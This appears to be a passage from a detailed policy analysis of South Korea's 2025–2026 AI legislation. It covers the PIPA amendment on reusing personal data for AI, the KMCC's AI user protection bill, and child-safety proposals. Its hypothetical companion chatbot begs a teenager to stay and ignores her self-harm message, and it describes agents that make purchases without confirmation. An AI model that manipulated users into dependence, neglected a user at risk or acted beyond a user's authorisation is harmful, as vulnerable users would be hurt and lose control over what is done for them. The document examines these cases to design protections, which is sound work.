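The amendment made this kind of exception permanent and gave the decision to the PIPC. It began as two bills from early 2025, one from each main party, which the Political Affairs Committee merged and approved on 14 May 2026. The Assembly passed the merged bill on 20 August. The government promulgated it on 8 September, and it takes effect on 9 March 2027.

It lets a company reuse personal information that it has already collected lawfully, in its original form and without new consent, to develop or improve AI. Shin & Kim's *「개인정보 보호법」 개정안 국회 정무위원회 통과* (2026) sets out the conditions in the committee's text, and Jang reports that the main content did not change afterwards:

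1. Anonymised or pseudonymised data would make the AI difficult to develop.
2. The company has put in place the safeguards that a presidential decree will define.
3. The purpose is to serve the public interest, to protect the people concerned or third parties, or to promote the interests of society, and the risk of unjustly harming anyone's interests is markedly low.
4. The PIPC has reviewed and approved the use.

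All four requirements must be met. The PIPC's unofficial English press release puts "or" between the requirements on the difficulty of using altered data and on the public interest, which would make the exception much wider, but this looks like a translation error. Shin & Kim and the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI) both treat the requirements as cumulative.

Within its scope, the approval can exempt the company from much of PIPA: the limits on using data for new purposes, the duties to notify people individually, the special rules on sensitive data and resident registration numbers, and the restrictions on cameras and on sending data abroad for processing. Shin & Kim call the scheme a de facto permit system. It is a big change from the prior adequacy review of 2023, in which the PIPC helped companies work out how to comply with the ordinary rules.

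The PIPC can attach conditions to a permit. If the project involves sensitive data or meets other criteria in the decree, the company must assess the risks before the PIPC decides. The company must describe the use in its privacy policy, and the PIPC must publish the applicant's name, the main points of the case and a summary of any risk assessment. The PIPC must then check regularly that the company is keeping to the terms. It must stop the processing if the company lied, no longer meets the conditions, or fails to start within six months without good reason. Projects that closely resemble an earlier one can get a simpler review.

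On 23 November 2026 the PIPC published a draft of the decree for comment. Segye Ilbo's *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정* (2026) reports that companies would have to name a person responsible for the data and destroy it once they no longer need it. Segye Ilbo's *AI 개발에 개인정보 활용 길 열려* (2026) adds that high-risk projects would need a prior risk assessment and strict access controls.

### Privacy objections and replies

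KLRI, a state research institute, collected the arguments in December 2025, when the two bills were still separate. The basic objection is that people lose control of their data, because a company may now use data they gave for one purpose for another without asking them. Critics also asked why PIPA needed a second route when developers could already use pseudonymised data, and whether such a broad exception might leave the rest of the law with little effect.

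Supporters reply that pseudonymisation doesn't work for the data at issue, and that the PIPC's approval replaces consent. KLRI largely agrees. It considers a system based on prior consent too rigid for AI, but wants detailed safeguards so that people's rights remain meaningful.

The reply makes a convincing case for an exception but a weaker one on consent. People who consent know about the use, but those whose data falls under a permit may never find out, because the company doesn't have to notify them individually. PIPA's general right to ask a company to stop processing isn't on Shin & Kim's list of suspended rules, so it may still apply. But to use it, a person would first have to learn of the processing from the privacy policy or the PIPC's website.

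Critics also doubt that anyone can apply the terms "public interest" and "interests of society" consistently. Others worry that a strict reading would make the exception useless to business. KLRI answers that a project can make a profit and still qualify if it brings wider benefits. Jang expects companies to have to show effects such as better security or accessibility, since convenience or faster development alone would not be enough. KLRI also thinks most companies will struggle to prove that altered data would be inadequate, which would make the exception narrower in practice than its critics fear.

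Much therefore depends on how well the PIPC reviews applications. Its full commission, whose members are mostly part-time, makes the decisions. KLRI called for more reviewers and a dedicated team to supervise projects after approval. The simplified procedure will reduce the workload, but it makes the first decision of each kind more important, since later applicants can rely on it.

### Non-personal training data

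Lee Hun-gi of the Democratic Party proposed a bill on 26 June 2026, while the amendment was before the Assembly. It would write into the Framework Act the principle that companies may train AI on data that isn't personal information. Ahn Se-jun reports that the bill aims to fill the legal gap in areas that PIPA does not directly govern.

PIPA would cover personal data, with the PIPC deciding case by case, and the Framework Act, which MSIT administers, would state a general permission for all other data. But a real dataset can contain both kinds. A delivery robot's recordings, for example, include faces as well as pavements, shop signs and sensor readings. If the company removes the faces so thoroughly that nobody can identify anyone, the recordings fall outside PIPA and Lee's principle would apply. If it needs the faces to predict where people will walk, it needs the PIPC's permit. If it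 removes them badly, it may believe the Framework Act's permission applies while it is violating PIPA.

KLRI considers some personal data in AI training sets inevitable. It warns that language models can infer traits such as gender or race from ordinary text, and can memorise and reveal personal information, so data that looked harmless can later become a privacy problem. A third proposal, to promote trade in training data through the law on the data industry, would add another set of definitions. KLRI recommended using one definition of training data across all three laws and stating that PIPA takes precedence whenever personal data is involved. Companies would then know which law to follow, though someone would still have to decide whether a given dataset contains personal data.

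There is little evidence that MSIT and the PIPC have clashed here, although it is an obvious place for them to do so. KLRI mentions only a "possibility" of competition between AI and privacy regulators. Hong Jong-hyun's *인공지능기본법의 제정에 따른 개인정보보호법과의 관계에 대한 공법적 고찰* (2025), a law article on the AI Basic Act and the Personal Information Protection Act, discusses jurisdictional disputes in general terms but identifies none between these two bodies. The PIPC came closest to criticism in its August press release, where it argued that exemptions in industry-promotion laws had not protected privacy well enough and that the legal basis for them belonged in the general privacy law. MSIT approves sandbox trials under such exemptions, but the PIPC did not name the ministry.

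## The separate user protection bill, 2025 to December 2026

The communications commission (KCC) kept pursuing its own AI law after the Assembly voted to put MSIT in charge of the Framework Act. On 14 January 2025, less than three weeks after that vote, the KCC published a work plan that again included the AI user protection bill it had first announced in March 2024. According to Shin & Kim's *『2025년 방송통신위원회 업무계획』 발표 및 시사점* (2025), the bill would vary companies' duties by type of AI, let the commission evaluate how well companies protect users, and create a procedure for mediating disputes. The law firm contrasts the bill with the Framework Act, which it sees as focused on industry growth.

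For generative AI, the KCC planned to start with a voluntary user protection guideline. It would show companies how to make their services explainable and which technical and administrative safeguards to adopt. The commission also planned a website where users could report risks. Shin & Kim advised companies to take the guideline seriously even though it was voluntary, because its contents could become law if demand for protection grew.

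### The January 2026 guide to existing law

On 20 January 2026, two days before the Framework Act took effect, the KMCC published a guide to how two older laws apply to AI services. Legal experts and the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a state research institute, had worked on it since March 2025. The PIPC had published similar guidance on how PIPA applies to AI in 2023.

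Asia Business Daily's *Broadcasting, Media, and Communications Committee Publishes User Protection Law Guide* reports that AI services can fall under both the Telecommunications Business Act, as "value-added telecommunications services", and the Network Act, as "information and communications services". The first classification has clearer consequences, because a company in that class must not harm its users' interests or fail to tell them important facts. The commission could easily penalise a chatbot company that obscured the price of its subscription, since Shin & Kim note that it had already penalised vague notices about fees and exaggerated claims about paid memberships.

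The Network Act is harder to apply. Its rules on illegal and harmful content concern "distribution", which fits a public post better than a private chat. Lee Jin-ho reported in Digital Today that the researchers concluded that whether content counts as distributed may depend on how people use the service. A dangerous answer that a chatbot gives one person in private may therefore fall outside the act. The KMCC's researchers later based much of their case for a new law on that gap.

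### Cooperation with MSIT and the bill's revival

On 10 June 2026, MSIT and the KMCC launched a vice-ministerial policy council. Ahn Se-jun's *과기정통부-방미통위 정책협의체 출범* (2026) lists three areas of work: AI, media and streaming, and digital regulation and user protection. The firmest commitments concerned data, including broadcast video that the KMCC would supply to MSIT's AI data hub. The two bodies also agreed to prepare a user protection system together, but Ahn's account does not specify which body's law would contain it.

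Three months later the KMCC announced its own bill. At a breakfast forum on 11 September, commissioner Ryu Shin-hwan said that soft rules should protect innovation and that binding law should cover areas of real harm. Park Soo-hyung's *방미통위, 'AI 이용자 보호법' 만든다* (2026) describes the bill at that stage. It would apply to AI services that people use over communications networks. Companies would have to give users information and cover certain matters in their terms of service. Users would have rights to access AI services, to refuse them and to decide what information they provide. The bill kept the evaluations and dispute mediation from the 2025 plan. Park Jun-ho's *방미통위 'AI 이용자보호법' 제정 추진* (2026) also lists a right to demand an explanation, so the proposed law now included part of what the KCC had planned as voluntary guidance.

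By the end of the month the bill looked less urgent. On 30 September, KMCC chair Kim Jong-cheol presented a programme that included a separate system for protecting AI users, but Park Soo-hyung describes this as a medium- to long-term goal. Amendments on AI labels and recommendation algorithms would come first.

Lawmakers were more impatient, mostly about children. In June, Cho In-cheol of the Democratic Party filed a package of bills on safe design for young users, which Park covered in *조인철 의원, '우리아이 AI 안심 패키지법' 발의* (2026). At the Assembly's audit of the KMCC on 12 October, Lee Ju-hee of the same party asked Kim about Zeta, a Korean app on which people talk to AI characters as friends or lovers. Lee said that users spent 110 million hours a month on it, more than twice as long as on ChatGPT, and that almost nine in ten were in their teens or twenties. Lee also cited a survey by the children's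 charity Green Umbrella, which found that 52% of teenagers who had asked a chatbot about self-harm, suicide, violence or sexual content had received a specific answer.

Kim agreed in principle that there should be a legal response. Ahn Se-jun and Seo Hyo-bin (2026) report in *[2026 국감] 이주희 "청소년 AI 챗봇 제타, 보호장치 시급"* that Kim then offered to work with other ministries to either amend the Network Act or add to the Framework Act. Neither change would require the separate law that the KMCC had been planning for more than two years.

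### The November 2026 legislative principles

The National AI Strategy Committee soon made a separate law harder to justify by adopting principles on 6 November for ministries that want to legislate on AI. According to Kim Dong-won's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (2026), the committee did so because members and ministries had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in the 29 months between the opening of the current Assembly and 19 October. The previous Assembly had 170 in four years, so the monthly rate in the current one was about 4.7 times as high. The count includes any bill that mentions AI, so it overstates how many would regulate it.

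The committee set four principles:

- **The Framework Act comes first.** If that Act or another existing law can deal with a problem, ministries should amend it or revise its subordinate rules, and should not write a new independent law.
- **Defence and national security need their own law.** The Framework Act excludes them, so ministries should consider separate legislation there first.
- **Companies should be able to predict the rules.** Ministries should clarify existing standards before they add duties.
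- **The government should respond quickly to harm.** If misuse of AI creates a real risk to people's lives, bodies or basic rights, and existing law cannot easily deal with it, the government will legislate quickly.

The committee also allowed for separate laws in areas where speed matters to industrial competitiveness, such as AI data centres. It will check whether ministries follow the principles. Ha Jung-woo, its full-time vice-chair, said in Cho Byeo-ri's *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"* (2026) that the aim was to put the Framework Act at the centre of every ministry's legislation. This favours MSIT, which gains from most of what other bodies add to the Act.

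### The outline of 30 November

On 30 November, Lee Ju-hee and KISDI held a forum at which Kwon Eun-jeong, a law professor at Gachon University, outlined the AI user protection bill. Kwon leads the research group that the commission has run on the subject since 2024. Seo Hyo-bin's *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* (2026) gives the fullest account.

The outline divides AI services into four types: generative, conversational, relational (such as companion chatbots) and agents, which carry out tasks for the user. A company's duties would depend on the type of service and the level of risk, but no company offering any of the four could exploit users' vulnerabilities, obstruct people who want to stop using or cancel a service, or distort the AI's results for its own or a third party's benefit. The last prohibition would presumably cover a shopping assistant that secretly favours a sponsor's products.

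Companies that run companion chatbots would face limits on designs that cause emotional dependence or excessive use. They would need a way to respond when a user is at risk of suicide or self-harm. They would also have to check the age of young users and turn on protective settings by default. Teenagers and their guardians could ask for limits on hours or features.

The bill would let users set and change what an agent may do, and the agent would have to ask before any important action. The company would have to keep records and provide a way to stop the agent immediately. If an agent acted without asking and caused a loss, the law would presume that the company was negligent. For example, if an agent bought a non-refundable flight without confirmation, the company would have to prove that it had not been negligent.

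The law would set out users' rights and companies' minimum duties. Industry codes of conduct would fill in technical details such as how to check ages. The government would approve the codes and evaluate companies' performance. Kwon said companies would have to meet every duty but could choose the technical means.

Companies that broke a prohibition or ignored a corrective order would face fines linked to their revenue, and some serious violations would be crimes. For a large company, these fines could be much higher than the Framework Act's maximum of 30 million won. The law would also apply to foreign companies and require them to appoint a representative in Korea.

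### A companion chatbot under both laws

Suppose a start-up runs an app with AI characters. A 15-year-old girl talks to one of them for hours every night. When she tries to log off, the character begs her to stay. One evening she writes that she wants to hurt herself, and the character carries on with the story.

| | Framework Act | 30 November outline |
|---|---|---|
| Telling her that the character is AI | Required in advance | Probably required, if the bill keeps the information duty from September |
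| The character begging her to stay | No specific rule | Restricted if it encourages dependence; possibly also a prohibited obstacle to leaving |
| Her message about self-harm | No specific duty unless the app is high-impact AI | The app must respond, for example by connecting her to a counselling service |
| Her parents' wish for a nightly limit | No specific right | They can request one |
| Who enforces | MSIT | Presumably the KMCC |

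The app is unlikely to be high-impact AI, because conversation for entertainment does not obviously fit the listed fields and MSIT has read the category narrowly. The Framework Act therefore gives the girl little beyond the notice and a label on the output. Even if she died and MSIT treated the death as an exception to its grace period, its investigators would be looking for breaches of duties that mostly do not apply to the start-up.

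The outline would do much more for her, but only if the app counts as a companion chatbot. If she had confided in a general-purpose assistant, the company could argue that its product was merely conversational. Kim Hwi-hong, a KISDI researcher, wanted to close that gap by applying the companion duties to any service that offers continuing emotional exchange, as Nam Hyuk-woo reports in *이주희 의원 "AI 정서적 의존·에이전트 위험, 실효성 있는 보호 체계 마련할 것"* (2026).

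The two laws would overlap on the notice. Under Article 5 of the Framework Act, special provisions in other laws already take priority over the Act, and Kwon wants the new law to have that priority as a special law on protecting AI users. If a company had already taken an equivalent measure under an existing law, the bill would adjust the duplicate duty. One notice should then be enough for the start-up, as long as both regulators agree that it is equivalent. Kwon conceded that the bill would need very precise provisions to prevent the laws from imposing overlapping duties and penalties.

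### Does the bill fit the exceptions?

The bill's supporters have to rely on the exception for threats to life, body or basic rights, because the bill doesn't concern defence or data centres. Kim Dong-won describes this exception as covering *misuse* of AI. That might not include a chatbot character that begs a teenager to stay, since it may be working as its designers intended. Park Jong-jin's *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다* (2026) describes the same principle as an immediate response to "adverse effects", which would fit the chatbot better.

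There also has to be a real risk, and the best evidence of one in this debate is the Green Umbrella survey, which suggests that chatbots often answer questions they should handle with care. It does not show how many of those teenagers came to harm. The figures for Zeta are even weaker evidence, because long hours on an app can reflect either dependence or popularity.

The hardest requirement to meet is that existing law cannot easily deal with the problem. The bill's protections against self-harm have the clearest connection to people's lives, but Kim Jong-cheol had said that the Network Act or the Framework Act might accommodate that kind of protection. The rules on agents are more plausibly new, because Korean law on online content was not designed for software that acts on a user's behalf. But an agent's typical mistake, such as an unwanted purchase, costs money and does not endanger anyone's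 life. The KMCC could argue that property is also a basic right, but almost any consumer protection law would qualify on that basis.

The bill as a whole therefore does not fit the exceptions well, although the companion chatbot duties might. Even for those duties, the quick legislation promised under the exception could be an amendment. The principle on predictability also counts against a bill with this many new duties.

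None of this would necessarily stop the bill, because the principles guide ministries and a member of the Assembly can still file it. Lee Ju-hee sits on the committee that handles bills from both MSIT and the KMCC, and promised at the forum to work on principles for protecting AI users and specific duties for companies. If Lee filed the bill, MSIT could cite the principles that guide ministries against it in committee.

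### One law, or one more law?

Kwon argues for a single law because AI services can cause harm in different ways from older internet services. Regulators could deal with the older services by removing public content, but a companion chatbot can do harm gradually, in private, through its design, and an agent can do harm by exceeding its instructions. Kwon thinks separate amendments to the Framework Act, the Network Act and PIPA would leave users poorly protected and still add to companies' costs, so one law should bring together users' rights, companies' duties and the procedures for redress.

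This is a good argument for writing the user protection rules together. It is less convincing as an argument that companies would have fewer laws to follow, because the other three laws would remain in force. The start-up would still answer to MSIT for its label and to the PIPC for the girl's data.

Companies at the forum accepted the aim but feared this. Ko Eun-seop, a lawyer at the Korean AI company Wrtn Technologies, said it was unrealistic to prescribe individual design features by law and wanted ministries to consult each other first. Ko proposed trying self-regulation and then legislating where it fell short. The Korea Internet Self-governance Organization, an industry body, is already preparing guidelines for character chatbots with Wrtn and others. The guidelines cover disclosure that the character is AI, crisis response, over-reliance and age checks, which is most of what the outline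 would require of companion chatbots.

That overlap suggests that companies consider the duties workable, and it also gives them a reason to ask for more time. But voluntary guidelines bind only the companies that choose to follow them, and companies that profit from users' dependence on their apps have the least reason to do so.

Han Seung-hye of the Korea Internet Corporations Association warned that a company that builds a service on someone else's model could become liable for technical features it cannot change. In the example, the start-up can rewrite the character's instructions and add a crisis message, but it may be unable to retrain the model. Ko Min-soo, the KMCC's vice-chair, answered the industry only in general terms, saying that user protection should prevent harm without holding back innovation.

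### Calls for stronger remedies

Others at the forum thought the outline did too little for people after they had been harmed. Kim Ha-na, a lawyer at the firm Duyul, described a family suing over the death of a teenager who had been talking to a chatbot. The family would have to prove that the company was at fault and that its fault caused the death, but the company would hold the design documents and the conversation records.

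The outline's presumption of negligence would not help them, because it covers agents that act without confirmation. Kim wanted the law to require companies to keep records of conversations and let users see them. For high-risk services, Kim wanted it to ease the burden of proof or shift it to the company. Kim also called for group lawsuits. The right to see the records seems the easiest of these proposals to defend, since a court can hardly judge fault without the records.

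Shin Hye-jin, a senior prosecutor in Seoul, wanted the law to specify what care developers must take and when they are criminally liable for serious harm. Shin expected ministries to spend years consulting each other and said that even 2027 would be too late.

Stronger protection can also conflict with privacy. Oh Byoung-il, who heads the Digital Justice Network, warned that checking teenagers' ages could mean collecting personal information from every user. Oh also questioned whether the bill should protect only teenagers from addictive design, since such design affects adults too. The PIPC has an interest in age checks and stored conversations, and could invoke PIPA's clause on new statutes if it objected.

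MSIT was meanwhile working on compensation in its "AI for All" programme, which subsidises AI services for the public through three groups of companies led by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT. After a lawmaker asked who would pay if the AI gave someone wrong advice about a pension, the ministry said it would discuss terms of service that assign responsibility for handling claims. Seo Hyo-bin's *'모두의 AI' 피해 책임 '이용약관'에 명시 추진* (2026) reports that the ministry would also consider giving users access to their records. These measures were not a response to the KMCC's bill and would cover only the programme's services, but they address the same problem of proof as Kim Ha-na's proposals, and MSIT can try them without a new law.

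### The bill in December 2026

In early December the AI user protection bill was still a proposal. Neither Seo nor Nam names a speaker from MSIT or the PIPC at the November forum, so their coverage doesn't show how either body would receive the bill.

On 4 December Lee Ju-hee co-hosted another forum, this time on a draft Digital Safety Act for online platforms. Park Seo-rin's *"중독 유발 설계 막아야"…디지털안전법 제정 논의 본격화* (2026) describes a nine-chapter draft that defines addictive design, requires a guardian's consent before a child under 14 can join a service, and bars platforms from turning on addictive features by default for users aged 14 to 18. Ham Young-chul, a KMCC user policy official, fully agreed with the emphasis on prevention but said the draft had to fit with existing content review and remedies for victims.

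The draft could overlap with the AI bill on the girl's app, since both address addictive design and would protect teenagers by default. Choi Ho-woong, who chairs the digital committee of the lawyers' group Minbyun, wanted duties for AI developers as well, which would widen the overlap. Another speaker, Kwon Oh-hyun of the civic cooperative Parti, called 2027 the best chance to pass the Digital Safety Act, because a general election follows in 2028.
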